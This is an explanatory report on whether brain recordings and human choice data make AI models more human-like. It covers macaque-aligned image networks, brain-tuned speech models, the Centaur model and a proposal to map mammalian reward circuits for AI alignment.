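V1 processes simple features such as edges. In monkeys, the inferior temporal cortex (IT), near the end of the visual pathway, carries information about whole objects. For *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023, first released in 2022), Dapello, Kar and colleagues recorded from IT in six macaques. They trained networks to match those recordings while preserving the networks' accuracy at recognising objects, and checked the match on animals whose recordings were not used in training.

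The more closely a network's responses matched those of IT, the more its mistakes on individual images resembled people's, and the better it resisted adversarial attacks. This is one of the few experiments in which brain data made an AI system's behaviour measurably more human-like. The improvement carried over to pictures in a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the monkey recordings. This suggests that the network did not learn a general principle of vision from the monkeys, since such a principle should have applied to new objects too.

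Training image models on IT recordings may also do little to protect them from attacks. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) found that tiny image changes, designed to disturb individual recording sites in monkey IT, could completely alter which category a site preferred. Individual units in adversarially trained networks were already more stable than the monkey's neurons. Monkeys may get their reliable vision from combining many neurons, or their vision may be less reliable than people assume.

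In a 2026 successor, *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell trained a small network to match recordings from several stages at once (V1, an intermediate area called V4, and IT), then tested it on 19 kinds of image damage. They compared three mathematical methods of matching the network to the neurons. The best improved results on four kinds of damage, the second on two and the third on none. Replacing the neural data with randomised data had only a mild effect on the best method and none on the second. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from having an extra task during training, although Jain and colleagues conclude that the real data matter for two of the methods.

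The network was also far from the state of the art, with about 45 percent accuracy on clean images from 100 classes, so the result can't show whether monkey data would improve a strong modern model. The researchers chose this network because its layers correspond neatly to brain areas.

### How a brain alignment score works

These studies often judge a network by its brain alignment score. To calculate it, researchers show the same images to the network and to an animal or person. They use some of the images to fit a formula that predicts a neuron's response from the network's units, then test the formula on the rest.

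Suppose a network has two units, with activities a and b, and the best formula for one neuron is 1 + 2a + b. On four new images, the results are:

| Image | a | b | Predicted spikes | Recorded spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Cup | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.8. Neurons are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall short of 1. If the best possible correlation for this neuron is 0.9, the score is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Researchers then average the scores over many neurons.

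Neither unit in the example behaves like the neuron. The formula combines the two to match the neuron's response, so a high score shows that the network contains similar information, but not that it processes images in the same way. A score can also rise because researchers have more recordings, even if the network stays the same. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found that fitting the formula on more brain data raised scores more than any change to the network did.

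Another limitation is that most benchmarks use animals or people passively looking at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* describes recordings from two monkeys while they passively viewed images and while they actively told objects apart. It reports that networks matched the monkeys' IT cortex less well when the task was more demanding.

### Do better image models become more brain-like?

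Up to a point, they do. Gokce and colleagues scored more than 600 image models against eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Models with more training data and computing power had higher scores, but the gains shrank and then levelled off. The researchers describe this with a curve whose simplest form is

S = E − A X^(−α)

S is the score, X is the amount of data or computing, and E is the ceiling that the score approaches. A describes how far below the ceiling the models start, and α describes how fast they approach it. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in X would halve the remaining distance to E.

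Models with brain-like designs had an advantage only when training was short. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops inspired by the visual cortex, had a high alignment score after very little training, when vision transformers were still far behind. With enough data, the transformers caught up and sometimes overtook it. Biological structure seems to substitute for training data here, which could be useful where data are scarce, but a model with a high alignment score isn't necessarily accurate.

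*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) found that models kept becoming more human-like in their choices as they grew, even after their brain alignment had levelled off at about 0.48. The paper's curve predicts nearly perfect behavioural alignment at very large scales. If that holds, ordinary training will make image models behave more like people without help from neuroscience, at least on the recognition tasks tested.

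Training on brain recordings can raise the alignment score slightly above the plateau. Gokce and colleagues continued training a small vision transformer on a mixture of recordings and ordinary images. On average, its alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. A larger transformer scored 0.539 without any brain training. The gains carried over between datasets, and even between monkey and human recordings, so the network had learned something general. They also kept growing as the researchers added recordings, so larger datasets could have a bigger effect.

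Networks can become more brain-like as a side effect of engineering for other goals. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a correlation of 0.77, across 40 networks, between resistance to adversarial attacks and the ability to predict activity in monkey V1. Adversarial training made networks more like V1 even though it used no neural recordings, which may be why Dapello and colleagues found robustness and similarity to V1 together in their survey. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* likewise reports that resistance to attacks helped predict a model's fit to monkey neurons on natural images, whereas the usual measures of performance on unfamiliar images did not.

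A network that resists adversarial attacks does not necessarily process images as people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews conflicting evidence, including studies in which such networks made different mistakes than people did. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states the same conclusion in its title.

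### Did MICrONS achieve its aims?

The programme clearly succeeded at mapping. It produced the largest dataset to date that combines the activity and wiring of the same piece of cortex, and it found a general rule about how the neurons there connect.

It achieved much less in machine learning. IARPA's *MICrONS* reports that the teams delivered neuroscience-informed algorithms that coped better with noise in difficult visual scenes. It also reports that one of these algorithms outperformed the state of the art for the first time in mid-2019, but doesn't name the algorithm or the test. Li and colleagues' network fits the description of coping better with noise, though adversarial training protected against attacks far better. IARPA doesn't list human-like one-shot learning, clustering or scene parsing among the results. Li and colleagues mentioned early signs of better learning from few examples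 but gave no figures. Image models have since gained some of these abilities by training on huge collections of captioned pictures, without any data from cortex.

The gains that did appear required no more brain data than neural recordings. Li and colleagues recorded from V1 in several mice and published their network six years before the main MICrONS papers. The V1 front end used older measurements of single neurons, and the later networks used recordings from monkeys. None of these models used a measured wiring diagram, so they provide little evidence about whether cortical wiring would help AI.

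Supporters of the original plan could fairly argue that the map arrived too late for its intended use. IARPA wanted each round of experiments to improve the next algorithm within five years, but the detailed wiring results took about twice that long. A network built from the MICrONS map would still rely largely on connections that nobody has thoroughly checked. Like the worm and fly maps, the map also lacks many of the chemical and electrical properties the network would need. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, suggest using AI to estimate the missing values from recordings of the same tissue, a task for which the MICrONS dataset is especially well suited.

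## Language models trained on human brain recordings or human choices

Brain recordings from monkeys made an image network's mistakes somewhat more like people's. Researchers have tried two ways of making language models more human-like, and neither needs an emulation. One is brain-tuning, which trains a model to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. The other trains a model to predict people's choices in psychology experiments and uses no brain data. If training on choices works as well as training on brain recordings, AI developers have much less reason to record brains.

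### Why brain data might help

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, lists training on brain data as one way neuroscience might make AI safer. They reason that text and choices show what people do but reveal little about how they do it. Suppose two pupils answer every question on the ten times table correctly, one from memory and the other by adding. Their answers are identical until someone asks for 12 × 13. Recordings of their brain activity might have revealed the difference earlier. Similarly, a model that matches both human brain activity and human answers might behave more like a person in situations its training didn't cover.

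The roadmap also doubts that enough brain data exist for this to work. Both the hope and the doubt apply to brain-tuning.

### How brain-tuning works

In 2019, researchers fine-tuned a text model called BERT on scans of people reading a chapter of a book. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, applied the idea to models that process spoken language. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen a few seconds after neurons become active. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and gives one number for each. The procedure had six steps:

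1. Eight people listened to 27 stories from the Moth Radio Hour podcast, while the scanner took an image about every two seconds. Each person provided 6.4 hours of data, or 11,543 images.
2. The researchers paired each image with the audio that came before it, allowing for the slow response of the blood.
3. They kept only voxels that responded fairly consistently when the person heard the same story again. This left 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person.
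4. They added an output layer to a speech model. It averages the model's internal activity over a stretch of audio and uses the average to predict every voxel.
5. They adjusted the output layer and most of the model to make the predictions more accurate, producing a separate model for each listener.
6. They tested the model on a story it had not heard in training, and then on ordinary language tasks.

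If ō is the averaged internal activity, the predicted scan is R̂ = Wō + b, where W and b are the numbers in the output layer. Training reduces the squared error, added up over all voxels v:

L = Σ_v (R̂_v − R_v)²

If a voxel's recorded value is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.3, the voxel adds 0.25 to the squared error. Raising the prediction to 0.6 cuts that to 0.04. Training can achieve some of this improvement by changing only the output layer. But if the voxel responds to something the model doesn't yet represent, such as whether the speaker is describing a place, training also pushes the model to represent it. After training, the model needs only audio as input.

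### What improved, and compared with what

Moussa and colleagues tuned versions of three speech models, each with about 90 million parameters. The brain alignment scores of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT rose by about 30 percent in the regions associated with meaning, but Whisper's did not rise significantly. None of the models improved significantly in the primary auditory cortex, which processes simpler features of sound.

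The tuned models did better on five of six tasks, including recognising speech and working out which of 46 actions a spoken request called for. The exception was recognising emotions, where one family improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The researchers also trained models on other targets to see whether the scans were responsible:

| What the model learned from | Effect on language tasks |
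|---|---|
| Scans matched to the right audio | Better than the original model on nearly every task |
| Scans matched to the wrong audio | Generally worse than the original |
| More of the same story audio, without scans | About the same as the original |
| Internal activity of a larger speech model | As good as the original or better, but generally behind the matched scans |
| Internal activity of Llama 2, a text model | Better on two tasks, and slightly ahead of the matched scans on both |

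The control in the second row is more convincing than its equivalent in the mouse experiments. Using mismatched human scans removed the gain, whereas shuffling the mouse data left more than half of it. The speech models were therefore using real information about how listeners responded.

The last row is a problem for anyone hoping to improve AI this way, because Llama 2's internal activity costs almost nothing to collect. Llama 2 helped on the same two tasks where the scans helped most, so a developer could have had the largest gains without scanning anyone. (The researchers tested this control only on Wav2vec2.0.)

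These two tasks are also odd evidence of "semantic understanding", the ability named in the paper's title. One is to identify the speech sounds in a clip. The other is to tell apart three types of sentence, which the dataset's designers defined largely by their sounds. For one type, every speaker reads the same two sentences, so recognising a few words would be enough to identify it. Moussa and colleagues call the tasks semantic partly because training on text models helped with them. But a text model also contains information about each word's identity, which largely determines its sounds. The spoken requests are a better test of meaning, and brain-tuning helped there too.

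The benefit of brain-tuning shrank as the models grew. It brought the small version of HuBERT close to a version with 320 million parameters, so the scans partly substituted for size, much as brain-like structure substituted for training data in image models. Developers who can afford a larger model may therefore gain little from brain-tuning. However, using more scans increased the benefit.

### Later studies, including some failures

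A year later, Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained a single model on brain recordings from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The tuned model needed about a fifth as much data from a new person to predict that person's brain activity as well as the original model did. With all the data, its alignment with brain activity was up to 50 percent higher than the original model's. The improvement also held for 16 people in another study who had listened to a different story.

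The results for AI were less encouraging. Moussa and Toneva tested only the two sound-related tasks, and with enough data the brain-tuned model matched the model trained on Llama 2 but did not overtake it. The brain-tuned model always predicted brain activity better, so the scans contained something that Llama 2 lacked, but it didn't help with either task. Alignment with the auditory cortex fell slightly, perhaps because the much larger language regions dominated the training.

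Several other studies suggest that brain-tuning teaches models something general about how brains process language. *BrainWavLM* (2025), from a different group, also improved predictions for a person whose scans were not used in training. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) reports a better match to the order in which the brain processes speech. According to *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), models tuned on scans also became better at predicting recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. Models that had learned only the quirks of blood flow, which the scans measure, should not have improved on electrical signals. *RABBiT* (2026) is designed to predict a new listener's responses with few or no scans of that person.

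All four studies mainly concern predicting brain activity. Evidence that brain data improves AI comes from a more scattered set of experiments, some of which *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026) lists. Training on brain scans has improved networks on several listening tasks, and training on scans of bilingual people has improved text models on multilingual tasks.

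*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes the opposite experiment, in which models were trained to predict brain activity badly while remaining about as good at predicting words. They became worse at linguistic tasks than control models that kept their alignment with the brain. This shows that the information shared by brains and language models is useful for language. The original models had learned that information from text, so the result doesn't show that a model needs brain scans to acquire it.

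### Hours of scans and trillions of words

Rough numbers are enough to check the roadmap's concern about quantity. People speak about 150 words a minute, or 9,000 words (roughly 12,000 tokens) an hour. Llama 3.1, a fairly typical large language model from 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The middle row below is the full Moth dataset, in which three people heard 16.1 hours of stories and five heard 6.4 hours. The last row is Stanford University's planned collection, on the generous assumption that people hear continuous speech throughout.

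| Brain data | Hours | Tokens heard, counting repeats | Compared with Llama 3.1's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listener in the first brain-tuning study | 6.4 | 77,000 | 1 part in 195 million |
| All eight listeners, full dataset | 80 | 960,000 | 1 part in 16 million |
| Stanford plan | 14,000 | 168 million | 1 part in 89,000 |

Recording a person's brain responses to as much text as Llama 3.1 was trained on would take 1.25 billion hours in a scanner. No laboratory could collect that much data, so brain scans can only supplement text as training data.

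Counting words understates the amount of data in the scans. At 40,000 voxels per image, one listener's 11,543 images contain about 460 million numbers. But neighbouring voxels and successive images are very similar, and much of the recording is noise, so they contain far less useful information than that total suggests.

A small supplement can still be worthwhile. The 6.4 hours are less than 0.7 percent of the 960 hours of audio that Wav2vec2.0 was originally trained on, and about 0.001 percent of Whisper's 680,000 hours, yet Whisper's scores on the language tasks rose substantially.

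*How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (2026) derives how many ordinary training examples a given amount of brain data can replace. It notes that researchers have had little theory for predicting when brain data help or by how much. Suppose an hour of scans improved a speech model as much as 100 hours of transcribed audio. Scanning would make economic sense only if it cost less than collecting and transcribing that audio. That seems unlikely for English, where recordings are plentiful, and more plausible for a task where good examples are scarce.

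### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues took the second approach in *Centaur* (2024; final version in Nature, 2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain English transcripts of the instructions, what each participant saw and what they chose. The experiments included gambling, memory tests and learning which of several options pays best. The collection, called Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

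The researchers started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained a small set of added weights to predict the choices. They measured error with the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. The error is 0.69 if the model gave that choice a probability of 50 percent, and 0.11 if it gave 90 percent.

On participants whose data was not used in training, Centaur's average error was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a participant actually made, while the others assigned 56 or 57 percent. This is a solid improvement, especially for one model compared with many specialised ones, but human choices remain hard to predict.

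Predicting the choices of new participants in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test, so the researchers also changed the experiments. They replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, gave people three options in a type of task that had always had two, and tried logical reasoning problems of a kind missing from Psych-101. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in all three cases.

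The model's internal activity also became better at predicting brain scans, although its training included none. The researchers tested this with scans of people making a series of choices for rewards and of people reading sentences. Data on choices can therefore make a model's internal representation more human-like, as well as its behaviour. The reason is less clear. A model has to keep track of rewards to predict choices, and the brain of the person choosing also keeps track of them. A model trained to win as many rewards as possible, without imitating anyone, might also have become better at predicting the scans.

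As with the chess program trained on amateur games, predicting people well does not make Centaur more capable or give it human motives.

### Does Centaur understand the task?

The two-step task, one of the experiments, illustrates what critics find missing. A participant picks one of two spaceships and sometimes finds treasure where it lands. Ship A usually flies to a red planet and ship B to a blue one, but sometimes they swap. If ship A unexpectedly flies to the blue planet and the participant finds treasure there, someone acting from habit will choose ship A again because it led to a reward, while someone who plans will switch to ship B because it is more likely to fly to the blue planet.

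People differ in how much they plan, and when Centaur played the game by itself, its simulated players varied in much the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts this match but objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. That objection isn't decisive, because a network as large as Centaur could have learned a planning mechanism that nobody designed. Researchers would have to examine its internal activity to find out.

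Tests that change the instructions are more direct. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University removed the instructions from several of the original experiments. In a second version they kept only the record of choices, and in a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. A model that understood the order should have predicted J every time. But Centaur kept predicting the choices people had made in the original experiment, and it still outperformed the specialised models in some tasks. Its predictions were most accurate with the original instructions, so the instructions had some effect.

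Liu and Ding's results suggest that Centaur relies heavily on patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat whatever worked last time. But the third version is a slightly unfair test of understanding. If a transcript opens with an order to answer J and then shows a person giving other answers, a sensible observer would conclude that the person isn't following the order. A better test would ask Centaur to predict the person's first choice, before the transcript contains any others.

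*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, reports stranger failures. People can usually repeat about seven digits from memory, whereas Centaur could repeat as many as 256. When asked about reaction times, it could give answers of one millisecond, which is impossible for a human. Centaur seems to behave like a human in experiments that resemble its training data and like an ordinary language model elsewhere. The roadmap expressed hope that brain data would prevent this kind of failure.

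Bowers and colleagues also complain that Centaur explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) likewise disputes that a model explains how people think just because it predicts them well. Binz and colleagues had partly answered this in their paper, where they describe Centaur as a first step towards a unified theory and a tool for finding better theories. In an experiment where people chose between products using expert ratings, the researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple strategy did not. They used these to revise the strategy until it predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. This shows that an unexplained model can help scientists find an explanation. It doesn't address the tests with altered instructions, which concern whether Centaur's predictions hold outside familiar experiments.

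### The dispute over models that predict the brain

Neuroscientists are having a similar argument about models of the brain itself. In March 2026, Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* announced a model that predicts how the human brain responds to complex sights and sounds. The Transmitter reports that several teams, including Meta, Stanford and Neuralink, are together betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. On 11 November 2026, The Journal of Neuroscience published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, who co-wrote the roadmap. They discussed whether models that predict brain activity can help explain it, and whether an explanation would also require a model of the body.

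Models with similarly high prediction scores can still differ in important ways. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* describes an experiment on leading image models that had seemed equally good at predicting brain activity. Researchers used each model to create images intended to drive neurons in monkeys to particular levels of firing, and some models did better than others. A developer who plans to train AI on a predictive model's output, as Li and colleagues did with their model of mouse cortex, should therefore look for evidence that the model works for new and unusual inputs.

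Stanford's Digital Brain Project is the largest of these efforts for which details are public. Stanford launched it on 2 November 2026 and intends to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years. That is about 140 hours per person, more than 20 times what each listener contributed to the first brain-tuning study. According to The Transmitter, the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are funding the project, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, and Stanford has declined to say how much.

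Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each covering a further area of mental life. The project will use two kinds of scanner. A very powerful fMRI machine locates activity to within about a millimetre but is slow. A wearable helmet, which detects the magnetic fields produced by active neurons, follows changes from one millisecond to the next but is poor at showing where they occur. In the first round, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. They will do this in one scanner and then the other, because the two do not record at the same time.

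The researchers hope that a model trained to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner can, and they think it could rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain. This is the most doubtful part of the plan, because a cubic millimetre of cortex contains many thousands of neurons and a scan measures only their combined effect. Two neurons firing 2 and 8 times a second could look the same as two neurons both firing 5 times. Timing and behaviour will rule out some of the possible firing patterns, but probably leave a huge number. The researchers could check the model's estimates against electrode recordings from surgical patients, though only for small parts of the brain.

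The project's stated aims are to advance neuroscience and, later, improve treatment. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) quotes Daniel Yamins, one of the researchers, asking where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. A model trained on healthy people watching videos may not be enough to answer this, because its training data will show what accompanies a change in brain activity but not what causes one. When Chan's article appeared, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

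Whether the result will be a digital twin is also debatable. Ruohan Zhang, quoted in the University of Warwick's *how close are we to a digital twin human brain*, uses the term only for a model of a particular person that keeps receiving data from that person's brain, so one model of 100 people would not qualify.

The project may also lead to better AI, though that is not one of its main aims. Stanford has promised to share its data and models, some of them under controlled access, with other researchers. The collection would have about 175 times as many hours as the full Moth dataset. Brain-tuning was still improving when Moussa and Toneva ran out of scans, so the new data would be a good opportunity to test whether brain-tuning can help larger models.

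### What did brain recordings add?

Brain data can add little if AI models trained on enough other material end up representing the world as brains do. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, discusses one such hypothesis, that networks trained on large and varied datasets converge on the same representations. Mineault treats convergence as the default for vision and looks for places where brains and networks still differ. Brain recordings could teach a model something new in those places.

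*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a brain-scan study of sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which use the same words to describe different events. The scans suggested that brains and large language models organise these meanings quite differently. But language models can usually identify who bit whom, so copying the brain's arrangement might make a model more human-like internally without improving its answers.

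Two recent results suggest that brain scans can also improve a model's answers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment on ten language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers identified patterns of activity that the models shared with scans of people performing tasks, and strengthened them while the models worked. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose by up to 13 percentage points beyond what training on language alone could provide. If typical gains are close to that maximum, this is the best evidence that brain data can help a large language model, and it conflicts with the finding that larger speech models benefit less.

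The other paper, *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), added small modules to a model that handles sound and images, and used brain data to guide the modules' first stage of training. The modules then helped with music and audio tasks unrelated to the recordings, and did better than randomly initialised modules of the same size. However, the random modules appear to have skipped the first stage, so some of the advantage may come from that stage's extra practice on audiovisual questions. Giving the random modules the same practice with scrambled brain labels would separate the effect of the brain data from the effect of the practice.

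In the speech experiments, which offer the most direct comparison with text, training on brain scans improved the model's match to the brain more than Llama 2 did, but it did not improve task performance more. Training on human choices, without any scans, improved Centaur's match to both human behaviour and brain activity. So far, therefore, brain recordings have most clearly made models' internal representations more human-like, with some promising but less settled evidence that they also improve performance.

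These experiments used different models, tasks and people, so they can't show whether training a model on brain scans as well as choices would add anything. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on people's choices, a second on the same choices plus scans of the people making them, and a third on the choices plus mismatched scans. They could then ask each copy to repeat a long list of digits. If the roadmap's argument is right, the second copy should be the most likely to forget some of the digits.

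## The proposal to map the brain's reward circuits for AI

Training on brain scans or human choices can make a model's behaviour and internal representations more human-like, but neither method targets the model's motives. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose addressing motives directly by mapping the circuits that lead mammals to bond, care for their young and control their impulses. AI developers could then use the maps when designing reward functions, the rules that determine how much reward an AI system receives during training.

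The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published the proposal in August 2025. Adam Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up temporary nonprofit companies to remove particular obstacles in science. Andrew Payne runs one of these companies, E11 Bio, which is developing cheaper ways to map brains. They know the technology well, but they have a stake in the kind of project they recommend.

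### Five brains for $150 million

Under the proposal, the US Congress would give the National Science Foundation (NSF) an extra $30 million a year for five years. About $50 million of the total would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and the rest would cover running costs. The project would map the whole brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat.

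Marblestone and Payne chose these animals for their contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. If only the vole has a particular circuit, it may be involved in pair bonding. But with one brain from most of the species, researchers could easily mistake a difference between individuals for a difference between species, since even two flies can differ a lot.

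A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, and mapping it with electron microscopes, the conventional method, could cost a billion dollars or more. The newer method chemically expands the tissue so that light microscopes can show nanometre-scale details. It also labels neurons with combinations of proteins that work like barcodes, which helps software tell neighbouring cells apart. Marblestone and Payne think the newer method could soon reduce the cost to about $30 million for the first brain, and less for later ones.

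In the first year, the project would release a pilot map of 10 cubic millimetres. By the end of the second, it would release a complete map of a male mouse brain, labelled with cell types and the main neurotransmitters. In the third year, it would label reward circuits and build an online viewer for AI laboratories, and in the fourth it would turn to the other three species. This schedule looks very optimistic, because the second-year map would be about 500 times as large as the MICrONS map of mouse cortex, which took about nine years.

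### Government interest without funding

In July 2026, the White House cited the proposal in *Science*, a report on research policy. The report suggests that a "hypothetical X-Lab" could help map reward and motivation circuits in various small mammals. X-Labs is a new NSF programme for independent research teams outside universities. According to the report, the maps should help doctors understand depression, addiction and autism, and give AI developers a "biological reference architecture" for more robust systems.

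The passage endorses the idea but commits no money to it. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), issued the same day, gave federal agencies their research priorities for the 2028 budget. It lists national missions in AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors, but none in brain mapping. Neuroscience appears among the priorities for basic biology.

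X-Labs could still fund the project, since NSF plans large, multiyear awards and further topics. One existing topic is sensing and imaging, but the deadline for proposals was 13 July 2026, eight days before the White House report came out. The selected teams were due to begin a nine-month trial phase in November. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have funded the Marblestone and Payne proposal. The US National Institutes of Health has a separate programme that includes electron microscopy of the mouse brain, but its stated goals concern brain function and disease.

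Some neuroscientists worry about where the money would come from. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics* quotes Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah, who sees room for large projects but fears that they will take money from basic research after recent federal cuts. Less funding for basic research would hurt this project too, because small laboratories do most of the experiments needed to interpret a wiring map.

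### The learning and steering subsystems

The theory behind the proposal comes largely from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also contributed to the essay. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from experience how the world works and how to get what the animal wants. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives and rewards.

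For example, evolution had to give children a steering subsystem that treats sugar on the tongue as good, but not any knowledge of ice cream vans. After a few visits to a van, a child's learning subsystem recognises the jingle and makes plans to reach the van.

Temporal-difference learning takes the reward r as given. Byrnes complains that neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms mostly study how the brain learns from r and neglect how it calculates r. He thinks part of that calculation produces the social instincts from which friendship and morality develop. If engineers copied the learning subsystem first, they would have a very powerful learner and no idea how to make it compassionate. This concern is close to Bostrom's reason for ranking brain-like AI as the least safe kind.

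The division between the subsystems is less clear than the theory suggests, because the steering subsystem also learns. In 2020, David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech reported that fighting experience strengthened synapses in a part of the hypothalamus that drives attacks in male mice. A map of the steering subsystem would therefore partly reflect the experiences of the animal that researchers mapped.

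### Why a map might help more with motives than with capability

Byrnes compares a connectome of the cortex to the weights of a trained AI model. An engineer who has a chess program's weights but not its training code can run the program and study how it judges positions, but can learn only indirectly how training produced those weights. Similarly, a map of an adult mouse's cortex mostly records what that mouse had learned. Researchers have also published tens of thousands of papers on mouse cortex, and Byrnes doubts that a whole-brain map would reveal much more about the cortex's learning rule.

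Researchers studying an innate circuit want to know its wiring. If genes connect a touch-sensitive pathway to a group of neurons that calms a lonely mouse, that connection is part of the mouse's social drive. Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that laboratories thoroughly characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would help researchers decide which groups to study first, though it would not replace these studies.

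A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain supports the claim that these regions are unusually varied. A team led by Evan Macosko and Fei Chen at the Broad Institute found an especially high diversity of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. Different cell types don't necessarily mean different drives, but the finding fits Byrnes's picture of many specialised circuits better than it fits a single uniform one.

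Experiments have also linked particular groups of hypothalamic neurons to social behaviour. In 2011, Dayu Lin, Anderson and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice, which then attacked females and even an inflated glove. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard reported that neurons containing the signalling molecule galanin promote parental care. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups, but activating these neurons made them groom the pups instead.

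These results show that small groups of neurons can control complex social behaviour. They are weaker evidence about rewards, because a neuron can trigger an action without the animal learning to value the result.

The main weakness in the case for mapping these regions is that the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides and hormones, and wiring is a poor guide to signals that travel outside synapses, as the worm experiments showed. The regions Byrnes most wants mapped may therefore be among the hardest to understand from a map. He would like the maps to include neuropeptides and their receptors, which E11 Bio's method might be able to label. The proposal promises neurotransmitters and cell types but doesn't mention receptors.

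### From a loneliness circuit to a reward function

Loneliness is a useful test of the proposal because researchers have already found part of the circuit. In 2025, Dulac's laboratory described two groups of neurons in the preoptic part of the mouse hypothalamus. One becomes active when a mouse is isolated and drives it to seek company. The other becomes active when the mouse rejoins its companions and helps satisfy its need for company. The mice had to touch other mice to satisfy this need.

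An engineer could represent the need for company with a number N, which starts at 0. Suppose it rises by 1 for every hour alone and halves for every hour in company:

Alone: N(t + 1) = N(t) + 1

In company: N(t + 1) = N(t) / 2

This doesn't yet say what the AI should receive as a reward. One candidate punishes it for being lonely, and the other rewards it for becoming less lonely:

Rule A: r = −N(t + 1)

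Rule B: r = N(t) − N(t + 1)

If an AI agent spends four hours alone and then two in company, its need goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3, 4, 2 and 1. Its rewards add up to −13 under rule A but only −1 under rule B, where relief at the reunion makes up for most of the earlier discomfort. An agent with constant company would score 0 under either rule. Rule A therefore gives an AI a strong reason to avoid solitude, while rule B gives it almost none, at least if later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

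Both rules are consistent with the same basic wiring: neurons that track isolation, neurons that respond to company, and connections from both to the reward system. To tell the rules apart, researchers would need to record the reward signal as a mouse becomes lonely and then recovers. That is only one of the steps still missing:

| Step | Current state for loneliness | Would the proposed map supply it? |
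|---|---|---|
| Find neurons that track the need | Done in mice | Already available |
| Trace all their inputs and outputs | Partly done | Yes |
| Measure how signals build up and fade | Mostly missing | Only in part |
| Find the rule that turns need into reward | Missing | No |
| Decide what counts as company for an AI | Missing | No |
| Train an AI with the rule and compare it with suitable controls | Missing | No |
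| Check that the drive works similarly in people | Missing | No |

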